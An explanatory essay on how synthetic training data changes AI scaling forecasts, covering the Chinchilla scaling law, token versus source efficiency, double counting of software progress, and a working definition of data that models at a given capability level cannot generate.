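# Training data that AI models cannot generate for themselves: how to define it and how it changes scaling forecasts

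## Training data, synthetic data and forecasts of AI progress

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, they are mostly text, such as web pages, books, computer code, and records of people or programs solving problems. Forecasters usually treat data as one of three inputs to AI progress, along with computing power ("compute") and better algorithms, and some expect progress to slow when data run short. The best-known forecast of this sort, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), projected that language models would use up the public stock of human-written text within a few years.

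That forecast counts text that people wrote, but developers no longer rely on such text alone. They also use models to rewrite web pages, write textbooks and solve practice problems, and then train new models on the results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) calls this synthetic data "a standard component" of training. If models can produce part of their own training data, the part that can run short is what models of a given ability cannot produce. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of that part or an estimate of its size.

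### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses most of the text. Developers collect web pages, books and code, strip out menus and boilerplate, delete duplicates, and then train the model to predict what comes next given the text so far. Nobody has to label the text, because the real continuation serves as the answer. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, to make the real continuations more probable. The loss is the model's average prediction error. A lower loss usually goes with better performance on other tasks, though some tasks improve in jumps and a few get worse.

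Training data is measured in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Villalobos and colleagues put a token at around 0.8 English words, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. Tokens are a better unit than words because some languages don't put spaces between words and computer code has no clear words. Published token counts can refer to either the size of the dataset or the total number of tokens processed in training, which is four times larger if the model goes through the dataset four times.

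A pretrained model only continues text. To make it follow instructions and finish tasks, developers fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), describes a version that needs no human judge. The model produces several answers to a maths problem, and a checker scores each one +1 or −1. The checker is a program, test or proof verifier that can determine whether an answer is right without being able to find it. Training then makes the answers that scored above the baseline more probable and the others less probable.

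An RL environment puts such a checker into a setting where the model can act. For example, it might contain a software project with a bug, tools for editing and running the code, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. Everything the model does there can become training data that no person wrote, though people still had to write the original software, choose the task and devise the tests.

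### The scaling law

How much text does a bigger model need? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants fitted to the experiments are about E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

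With those numbers, a shortage of text would limit how much larger models could reduce the loss. If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the last term stays at about 0.16, so no model, however large, gets below a loss of about 1.85. Halving that term takes roughly twelve times as many tokens.

In practice a developer starts from a compute budget. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed C a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Training is compute-optimal when the split between N and D gives the lowest loss the budget allows. To find that split, imagine making the model 1% larger and cutting the tokens by 1% to pay for it. At the optimum this swap gains nothing: the fall in the size penalty exactly cancels the rise in the data penalty, which requires

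a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

If a and b were equal, N and D would keep a constant ratio as the budget grew. Their product is proportional to C, so each would grow with the square root of C. The fitted values of a and b differ slightly, and under the formula, D grows as C to the power a/(a + b), or about 0.55. The two other methods in the same study gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.51. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires about ten times as much text by those two methods, or twelve to thirteen times by the fitted formula.

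Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, because shrinking the model raises the loss by 0.03 and the extra text lowers it by 0.09. As expected, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

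Much of the current worry about data comes from this result. The leading scaling study before it had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to train a larger model, with only 1.8 times as many tokens. Under that rule, a hundredfold increase in compute would require little more than three times as much text.

The Chinchilla scaling law has held up fairly well as a guide to dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, differing by up to 15.2%, and that the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under all three. The law is worse at predicting the loss itself, which forecasters extrapolate across gaps in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*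 (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well, but that its predictions get worse as the compute gap grows between the runs used for fitting and the run being predicted.

Many developers also deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A small model costs less to run, so a company with many users may use extra training compute to improve a small one. Meta trained LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The square-root rule still describes how demand for data grows along the compute-optimal path, but actual demand can be much higher.

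D only counts training tokens. In the Hoffmann experiments, the corpus was larger than any run needed, so fresh text was always available. Separate experiments are needed to tell whether repeated tokens, or tokens written by another model, lower the loss as much as fresh ones.

### Software progress

The constants in the scaling law apply to a particular training method, and methods keep changing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, defines software progress in its Gradient Updates newsletter as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the compute, the old budget can now achieve what previously required three times as much, and researchers say that "effective compute" has tripled. The newsletter's best guess is that the compute needed falls about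 tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, though its author thinks the underlying evidence is poor.

That definition mentions data, whereas researchers used to speak of "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI argues that most of the measured gain may come from better training data, including synthetic data. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates software progress also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that data will keep improving at the usual rate.

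The assumption matters most in arguments about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better AI software. That software makes them more capable or more numerous researchers, and the cycle speeds up without much additional hardware. Whether the cycle would speed up or die out is disputed, partly because of disagreement about data.

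### Forms of synthetic data

Synthetic data are training data that a model or simulator produced or rewrote. Many papers use the term only for model-written text. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use it for anything an automated pipeline produces for training, including scores, preference judgements and attempts that have passed a checker. The wider definition is more useful for forecasting because the narrow one makes it easy to overlook a model's successful attempts at human-written maths problems, even though no human wrote the solutions.

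The most common form of synthetic data in pretraining is rewriting, in which a model turns an existing web page into something easier to learn from. Niklaus and colleagues used models to rewrite pages as lists of questions and answers, tables, tutorials and maths problems with worked solutions, and released the resulting 486 billion tokens. In most of their tests, a rewriting model with 1 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion. That makes sense if the facts come from the page and the model only has to rearrange them. According to *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025), the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 all report substantial use of rewriting or gains from it. DatologyAI sells data preparation, so it has an interest in the method's reputation, but the developers it lists are competitors from two countries.

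A model can also write new text from a topic or a short prompt, and the content then has to come from what the model learned in training. *TinyStories* (2023) showed that this could work by training very small models on simple stories written by GPT-4. Cosmopedia, a later open collection, contains more than 39 million model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. Some methods fall between this and rewriting existing text. For the experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a model wrote multi-chapter textbooks from outlines that came from web pages, so the structure had a human source but much of the content came from the model.

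Distillation transfers ability from a stronger model, the teacher, to a weaker one, the student. The student may train on the teacher's finished answers. If its developers have full access to the teacher, it can instead learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which also indicate which wrong answers were nearly right. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the original training compute. However, a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Van Duijn and colleagues describe small students that learned more from the short reasoning of a modest teacher than from the long reasoning of a top model. Distillation also requires a stronger model to exist already, so it helps a laboratory that is catching up more than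 the one in the lead.

The leading laboratory can still train on its own model's attempts after they have been checked. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning with a checker also uses the model's attempts, but learns from the failures too. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the checker, which adds information that the model's output did not contain.

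What a model can learn from such data depends on what information the verifier has. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a pipeline for training assistants to use tools. One model invents a user who asks whether to take an umbrella to Leiden at the weekend. Another calls a weather service, receives a made-up forecast of rain on Saturday, and gives advice based on it. A verifier then confirms that the call was well formed and that the advice was consistent with the forecast. A model trained on thousands of these exchanges may become good at using weather services, but it will have learned nothing about the weather in Leiden.

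### Which data are running out

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), divides data shortages into three kinds, a division he credits to Herbie Bradley. In a shortage of quantity, the developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as Wikipedia articles. In a shortage of quality, the existing data cover the right skills but demonstrate them poorly, which experts might remedy by writing step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems. In a shortage of coverage, the data lack the knowledge or skill altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

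The remedies can conflict. Filtering out bad text raises quality but reduces quantity, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text for training without much harm to performance. They acknowledged that quality has no standard measure. Under their working definition, one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance, but the definition doesn't specify which tasks should be used to measure performance.

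For these reasons, "we are running out of data" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies which data, for which model and for what purpose. For example, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are 130 trillion tokens in Common Crawl, the archive from which most open training sets come, 510 trillion on the web that search engines index, and 3,100 trillion on the web as a whole. By these estimates, a developer who had used all of Common Crawl would have used only about 4% of the whole web.

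A company that wants to train a model largely on Chinese sources may already be short of text, while a rival willing to use English still has plenty. Chinese makes up 1.3% of the world's web content, according to Stan (2026), *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. If its share of tokens is similar, the indexed web holds less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, under half of what Meta used to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

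*大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes general models that converse fluently but struggle with medical consultations or equipment maintenance, because everyday web pages contain little specialist knowledge of either. The article also describes Mecka AI, which recruits ordinary people to wear motion sensors and record themselves making coffee or repairing equipment, then sells the processed recordings to makers of humanoid robots. Even another trillion tokens of web text would be a poor substitute for those recordings.

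## Choosing what to hold fixed: training tokens or real-world sources

A forecaster can count either the data that developers collect from people and the physical world or the tokens that the model processes during training. The two counts used to be close because developers trained on roughly what they had collected. When developers train on ten model-written versions of every page, the counts differ by a factor of ten or more, and whether a method seems to use data efficiently can depend on which count the forecaster uses.

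### Token efficiency and source efficiency

Token efficiency is how few training tokens, of any origin, a method needs to reach a given performance. Source efficiency is how little real-world data it needs to reach that performance, however many tokens a model generates from that data. Neither term is standard, and researchers tend to say "data efficiency" or "sample efficiency" for both, so readers have to work out which one they mean.

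Suppose a baseline method needs 100 million tokens of real text about lift maintenance to reach a certain score on a test. A new pipeline starts from 5 million real tokens. A model rewrites them as manuals, worked cases, and questions and answers until there are 100 million training tokens, and a model trained on these gets the same score. Training still takes 100 million tokens, so token efficiency has not changed. But the developer needs only a twentieth as much real text, so source efficiency has risen twentyfold.

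Other changes move the two measures in other ways. The numbers in this table are also invented, and every row reaches the same score:

| Method | Real tokens collected | Training tokens | Token efficiency | Source efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 million | 100 million | 1× | 1× |
| Generate text from a small source | 5 million | 100 million | 1× | 20× |
| Generate text that is less useful per token | 5 million | 200 million | 0.5× | 20× |
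| Use a better learning algorithm | 50 million | 50 million | 2× | 2× |
| Discard the worse half of the text | 100 million | 50 million | 2× | 1× |

The last row matters because much recent progress in training data has come from filtering. Filtering makes each training token more useful, but the developer still has to collect the text the filter throws away.

One equation connects the columns. Let k be the change in the number of training tokens that a developer gets from each real token. Then

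gain in source efficiency = k × gain in token efficiency

In the lift example, k is 20 and the gain in token efficiency is 1. Repeating data also raises k if the count of training tokens includes repeats.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tried to train the best possible model with 300 million parameters, starting with 200 million tokens of web text from 164,000 documents and using as much compute as they could. With real text alone, repeated as often as it helped, the loss was 3.55. When they had another model rewrite each document 32 times in the style of Wikipedia and added the rewrites to the training data, the loss on ordinary web text fell to 3.41. According to their scaling law, the original recipe would need 1.48 times as much real text to match that.

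So source efficiency rose by a factor of 1.48. The rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens, for a total of about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens. Training on 3.9 billion distinct tokens gave the same result as training on about 300 million real ones, so token efficiency fell roughly thirteenfold. A different method did better on both measures. Kim and colleagues cut each document into pieces and inserted generated reasoning that led from one piece to the next. This took about 2.2 billion synthetic tokens and raised source efficiency by a factor of 1.80.

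These factors do not count the real text used to train the generator. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a successor to the model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 times the 200 million tokens they counted. They give some reasons to think that the student model's gains did not come only from what the generator had already learned. For example, a student five times larger gained more from the synthetic text, although it had less to learn from the same generator. They expect similar gains when the generator and the student learn from the same real data, but they did not test this because training a capable generator from scratch was too expensive.

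Whether to count the data used to train the generator depends on the forecast. A company that already has a good general model but lacks text about lifts can leave that data out, because nobody has to collect it again. An estimate of how much human text it takes to build such a company's models from scratch has to include it, but only once, since the same generator can be used for thousands of subjects.

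Whether synthetic data helps can also depend on whether compute is held fixed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examines a method in which a model trains first on synthetic data and only then on natural language. Earlier work had reported that this warm-up lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 8.6%. When the new experiments held the amount of natural language fixed and gave the warm-up extra compute, it could help, and so save some real text, at least where there was little natural language to train on. When they held total compute fixed, so that every warm-up step replaced a step on natural language, ordinary training did as well or better in every comparison, which means the warm-up saved no compute.

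*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses extra compute to get more from a fixed amount of real text. In one experiment, a model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained from 2.2 billion real tokens. Text generated from those tokens beat simple repetition by about 4 percentage points, with the same number of training tokens in both cases. Training and running the generator took extra compute. The paper argues that this is acceptable when real text is the scarce input, since further passes over a small corpus soon stop helping. A laboratory short of chips might reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify the extra compute.

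### When each measure is useful

The two counts can differ greatly, as they do for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of human games and then from 13,300 years of games against itself. People can become competitive in well under a year, so AlphaStar needed perhaps a few dozen times as much play as a person counting only the human games, its real-world data, and more than ten thousand times as much counting all its training data.

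Token efficiency is the better measure for estimating the cost of a training run, because the training program has to process every token wherever it came from. It is also better for judging learning algorithms. In the comments on that essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes discusses AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing 40 million games against itself. It used no human games, so its source efficiency, counted in human games, is infinite. Byrnes imagines someone showing that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". He would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how such systems work.

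Byrnes gives another reason to count generated practice when comparing machines with people. A person pays little attention to the outside world while mentally replaying a chess game, so imagined practice replaces experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes accepts that source efficiency is the useful measure for an engineer with plenty of compute and little data.

In the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson treats the amount of real-world data an AI system needs to learn a job as the relevant measure. If a model can learn bookkeeping from a few recorded examples and a great deal of practice material made from them, the practice material takes more compute but no more recordings of bookkeepers at work. A forecast of when AI could learn a particular occupation therefore needs this measure, source efficiency. Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language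 models has improved in ordinary training.

Prior experience complicates both measures. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and watching other people drive. The LessWrong essay compares those decades to pretraining and argues that it is unfair to set thirty hours of lessons against a self-driving system's whole training history. Byrnes accepts the comparison but disputes what follows from it, replying that no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, self-driving cars would have been far easier to build. Forecasters should count prior data for both the human and the AI system, or for neither.

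The two measures also correspond to different kinds of improvement. Developers can improve how they make training data, for example with a pipeline that turns 5 million tokens into 100 million useful ones. They can separately improve how a model learns from the data it is given, for example with a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters.

Self-play makes the boundary between data and algorithms less clear, since the learning algorithm produces the data. One reader of Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argued that synthetic data, which Byrnes had put under data, should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms improve it. Either label is defensible, as long as a forecast doesn't count the same gain under both.

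### Counting each gain once

Suppose there are 1 billion real tokens about lift maintenance in the world, and the invented pipeline works equally well on all of them. It turns them into 20 billion training tokens, each as useful as a real one. This is a twentyfold gain, equivalent to having 20 billion real tokens and using the old method.

A forecaster can reach that figure in two ways. They can count the stock as 1 billion real tokens and multiply by the twentyfold gain in source efficiency, or count it as 20 billion training tokens and multiply by 1, because token efficiency has not changed. Multiplying the stock of training tokens by the gain in source efficiency would count the same gain twice. A forecaster could make this mistake after reading in one place that synthetic data has expanded the supply twentyfold and in another that software progress has cut the need for data twentyfold.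 They may multiply the two and get a 400-fold gain from a single pipeline.

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the error would be large. Increasing training tokens twentyfold from 1.4 trillion would cut the data penalty from 0.16 to about 0.07, and increasing them 400-fold would cut it to about 0.03.

Measuring the stock of data and every efficiency gain in the same unit prevents this double counting. If the stock is measured in real tokens, generated text counts toward source efficiency and must not also enlarge the stock. If the stock is measured in training tokens, generated text enlarges it, and the efficiency term may include only gains in token efficiency.

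Researchers usually measure software progress in compute, which can miss gains in source efficiency. In the invented example, the new pipeline trains the same model on the same number of tokens, so training takes as much compute as before, and generating the text takes some more. By that measure, the pipeline shows no software progress, despite a twentyfold gain in source efficiency. The gain matters only to a developer who would otherwise run out of real text.

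Software progress can also lower token efficiency. The Chinchilla rule, for example, counts as software progress because it saved compute, but it did so by using more text.

Before adding a separate term for better data to a published rate of software progress, a forecaster should check whether the rate was estimated with training data held fixed. If the data varied, the rate may already include gains from better data.

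Byrnes describes a similar error with hardware. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic improvements raised efficiency about fourfold each year. Byrnes suspects that some of this gain is double-counted. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, buy more chips, and find that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. If its engineers then get the figure back to 60%, they might reasonably call that a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted all the new chips at 60% should not count it again.

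### Data's share of measured software progress

Most published rates of software progress come from comparing how much compute models released at different times needed to reach similar performance. But a newer model usually differs from an older one in design, training method and data all at once, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference. In Epoch AI's review of software progress, Anson Ho lists studies whose central estimates range from threefold to twentyfold a year.

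Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such rates. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho credits better data and a few algorithms whose advantage grows with compute.

Ho is not fully convinced by either explanation. Some of the studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or by distillation and still found very fast progress. Also, when a large model generates the training data for a small one, researchers typically count only the compute that went into the small model, so the large model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency.

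*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various innovations, extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of that gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adopting the Chinchilla rule contributed another factor of 3.7.

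That leaves a gap of about 6.5-fold, which better data might partly fill. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They used other people's work to estimate its contribution at threefold or less, but left it out of their total because they thought the estimate was too uncertain. They also measured performance by loss, and Byrnes points out that better training data does little to lower the loss on a fixed body of text. A model trained on carefully chosen educational pages may be much better at answering science questions without being much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

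So how important data seems depends partly on the choice of test. Beren Millidge, who Ho thinks makes the best argument for the importance of data, was thinking of benchmarks. In an August 2025 essay, Millidge compared Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Their designs are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to larger datasets full of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions. Millidge thought Llama 2 might still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests this. The essay relied mainly on experience in the field and proposed settling the question by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

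Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues cite it in the latest version of their paper. The experiment used one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in architecture, optimiser and other settings. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on far larger web scrapes and uses a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

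Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at one compute budget, and measured how performance grew with compute across five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. Every run used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. For each combination they looked for the best way to divide compute between model size and training tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because losses measured on different collections of text aren't comparable.

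At 10^19 operations, training on the newest data took 12.0 times less compute than training on the oldest to reach the same score, while the newest model recipe cut compute by a factor of only 3.7. These savings work out to about 1.51-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold a year from recipes. On this test, Millidge's guess that data contributed more was right.

Patel and Han also measured the joint improvement and found 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about fifteenfold over the six years, well below the factor of 44 that comes from multiplying the two figures. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But even if the effects on scores add up at one compute budget, the savings in compute may not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap for algorithms. Together, the innovations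 they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7.

The experiment was small. Chinchilla, trained in 2022, took nearly 60,000 times as much compute as the experiment's largest runs. Patel and Han suggest that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Small runs would also hardly show the benefit of some improvements to model recipes that make it possible to train very large models at all.

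The benchmarks influenced the result too. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Much of its material probably does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in plain English. A test of legal or programming skill might have ranked the collections differently.

For forecasts of a data shortage, the experiment's most important limitation is that it did not test synthetic data or new data written by experts. Most of the collections were different selections from Common Crawl, so the twelvefold gain came largely from choosing better pages. This corresponds mostly to the filtering row in the invented table. Filtering raises token efficiency but does not reduce the amount of text that someone has to collect first. Text was also not scarce in these runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19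 operations are enough to train on only about 6 billion tokens, less than OpenWebText contains.

Byrnes reached a similar figure for data with a rougher method. A recent project called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might break down into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, and eightfold from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to see whether they could be consistent with the total, and did not measure them.

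Byrnes and Ho agree that better data has improved the best models, but they disagree about what the published rates measure. In the review, Ho attributes fast software progress partly to better data. Byrnes argues that better data can't explain much of the threefold annual rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study, because that study used loss. Byrnes thinks the study mostly measured the growing advantage of Transformers as developers used more compute. Byrnes also thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the correct choice of model size, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or around 30% a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 24% for model recipes.

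*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) finds a larger role for algorithms. Its evidence is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. All the entrants use the same text, so better data can't explain their progress. Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or thirtyfold in total. Some of this gain may come from tricks that work only for small models or only in this competition.

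Gundlach's total rises to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, when it includes better data and better use of data. The extra factor of ten comes from comparing GPT-2's smallest version with a modern replication. The original probably processed about 100 billion tokens. The replication needed fewer than 10 billion to match it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. But OpenAI seems to have repeated its dataset about ten times, whereas the replication used fresh text. Gundlach concludes that much of the gain came from how developers used the data, and that data quality alone accounted for perhaps two- to fourfold.

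This is also a real case in which the two efficiencies changed by different amounts. If OpenAI made ten passes, its 100 billion tokens contained only about 10 billion distinct ones, about as many as the replication used. Token efficiency rose about tenfold, while the amount of distinct real text hardly changed. For the largest GPT-2, the replication used up to 30 billion fresh tokens, so it may have needed three times as much real text as the original while processing less than a third as many tokens.

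These differences determine which rates a forecaster can combine. A forecaster can combine Gundlach's 1.6-fold a year with a separate term for better data, because the competition held the text fixed. Adding that term to Ho's tenfold a year would count better data twice, because Ho's rate already includes it. Patel and Han's 1.51-fold a year from data is safe to extrapolate only while there is enough unused raw text to select from. None of these rates measures how much less real text developers need now that models can generate more from it, so a forecast of when real text runs out needs separate evidence of that reduction.

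## Defining data that a model at a given level cannot generate

A forecaster who counts real-world data sources still has to decide which ones could slow progress. These sources provide data that models at a given capability level cannot replace with generated data at an acceptable cost. We can provisionally call this data non-synthesisable.

### A working definition

Li and colleagues offer the nearest published criterion. They extend their point about checkers to synthetic data in general, arguing that it can improve a model only if something outside the model adds information about the task. This helps to rule out pipelines that cannot work. But a forecaster usually wants to know whether generated data could replace a particular dataset, and a pipeline that adds some information may still teach a model much less than ten thousand real repair records would.

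*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds the useful practice of declaring in advance which resources a self-improving agent may use. It also separates being able to do a task from knowing which task to do. For example, an agent might be able to apply any company's expenses policy but still have to ask what a particular company's policy is.

The following working definition builds on both ideas, though neither source states it:

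A dataset X is non-synthesisable at capability level c if no available procedure using models up to level c can produce data that trains a learner to the same performance on real tasks as X does, within a stated tolerance. Besides the models, the procedure can use only a stated real-world source, set of tools and budget.

The learner is the model that trains on the data. The capability level is what the best available model can do, expressed as performance on named tasks with a stated computing budget and tools. To apply the definition, a researcher would train one copy of the learner on X and another on the generated data, G, then give both copies the same real tasks. With a tolerance of t, G can replace X if

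score(G) ≥ score(X) − t

G can be much larger than X, as long as the budget covers generating it and training on it.

One successful procedure is enough to show that a dataset is replaceable. Failures prove less, because someone may later find a better procedure using the same models. Calling data non-synthesisable is therefore a judgement based on the procedures known at the time, and it is more reliable when many people have tried and failed to replace the data.

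### Why each condition matters

Changing any one of the conditions can change the answer. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), which is about building small models for phones, reports that a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.637 at detecting spam after training on 100 real examples. Adding 362 generated examples raised the score to 0.935, close to the 0.944 it reached with 4,045 mostly real ones. For this learner and this task, adding a few hundred generated examples helped nearly as much as adding almost 4,000 mostly real ones.

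The same method did much worse at extracting information from biomedical text. Only 3% of the generated examples passed quality control, and the score dropped more than on almost any other task. Results also depended on the model being trained. On extracting calendar entries, a model with 4 billion parameters kept 98% of its full-data score with only 100 real examples plus generated ones, while a model with 0.8 billion fell 0.18 behind.

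In close cases, whether real data count as replaceable depends on the tolerance. In a test of recognising which of 151 kinds of request a user was making, training on one real example of each kind plus generated data gave a score 0.027 below the full-data run. The real data were therefore replaceable at a tolerance of 0.03 but not at 0.02. There is little point in setting the tolerance below the noise in the experiment, which was about 0.015 here.

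Whether data can be generated also depends on the choice of model and the budget. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, had models write problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, along with solutions and code for checking answers. Generating and checking 2,829 usable problems cost about $2,200, or 78 cents each, so a research group with only $300 could not have produced the dataset this way. Almost all the errors that the researchers found by hand were in problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found far fewer after switching to Gemini 3 Pro, although stricter grading of the later problems may explain some of the improvement.

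Woodward and colleagues also discarded every problem that GPT-5 failed to solve, including 31% of the hard problems that had passed earlier checks. This did little harm because the model they were training had only 7 billion parameters. A developer who used the same filter to train a model to surpass GPT-5 would discard some of the problems they most needed.

The stated source must include whatever the generator learned from. Woodward and colleagues point out that the models that wrote the problems for their experiment may have trained on the textbooks and papers used for testing. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can learn quantum field theory without human writing. The source must also exclude X, since otherwise copying X would count as replacing it.

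Tools can help produce training data that a model cannot generate alone. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), a program set up random scenes of pulleys, blocks and orbiting bodies, a simulator calculated what happened, and the pipeline turned the recordings into questions and answers. A language model that can't work out how a pulley system moves could not reliably write those answers, but it can learn from them.

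The definition says "models up to level c" because the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In *RSI-Env* (2026), which tests how well models can improve AI agents, a model working on itself reached 18.0% on a set of command-line tasks. Two stronger models working on it reached only 13.5% and 6.7%. This may be partly because the stronger models often stopped early. In other runs of the experiment, they used between 1 and 7 of the 30 hours allowed, while the model working on itself used at least 24. A developer can still use an older model if it works better than a new one, so data does not become harder to replace just because the strongest model is a poor teacher.

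### Three simpler definitions

Many definitions of synthetic data are based on its origin. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) adopts one from a report for the Royal Society, which covers data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates to solve a data-science task. But origin is an unreliable guide for forecasters deciding which data is scarce. People wrote the answers in arithmetic textbooks, though a short program can produce any number of equally good ones. If an AI agent runs a real chemistry experiment and logs the result, the log is machine-generated, even though no model could have written it reliably without the experiment.

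A second approach is to ask whether generated data look real. The same article describes synthetic data as an attempt to "closely mimic" the statistical properties of real data. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) explains why this test can mislead. A generated conversation between a doctor and a patient can read well and still contain a medical error, which a model trained on it then learns. Conversations about rare conditions are especially hard to generate because the generator was trained on few examples of them. A model trained on generated conversations may therefore do well on synthetic test conversations and badly on real ones. The survey recommends training on synthetic data and testing on real data, as in the working definition, but found that few studies did so.

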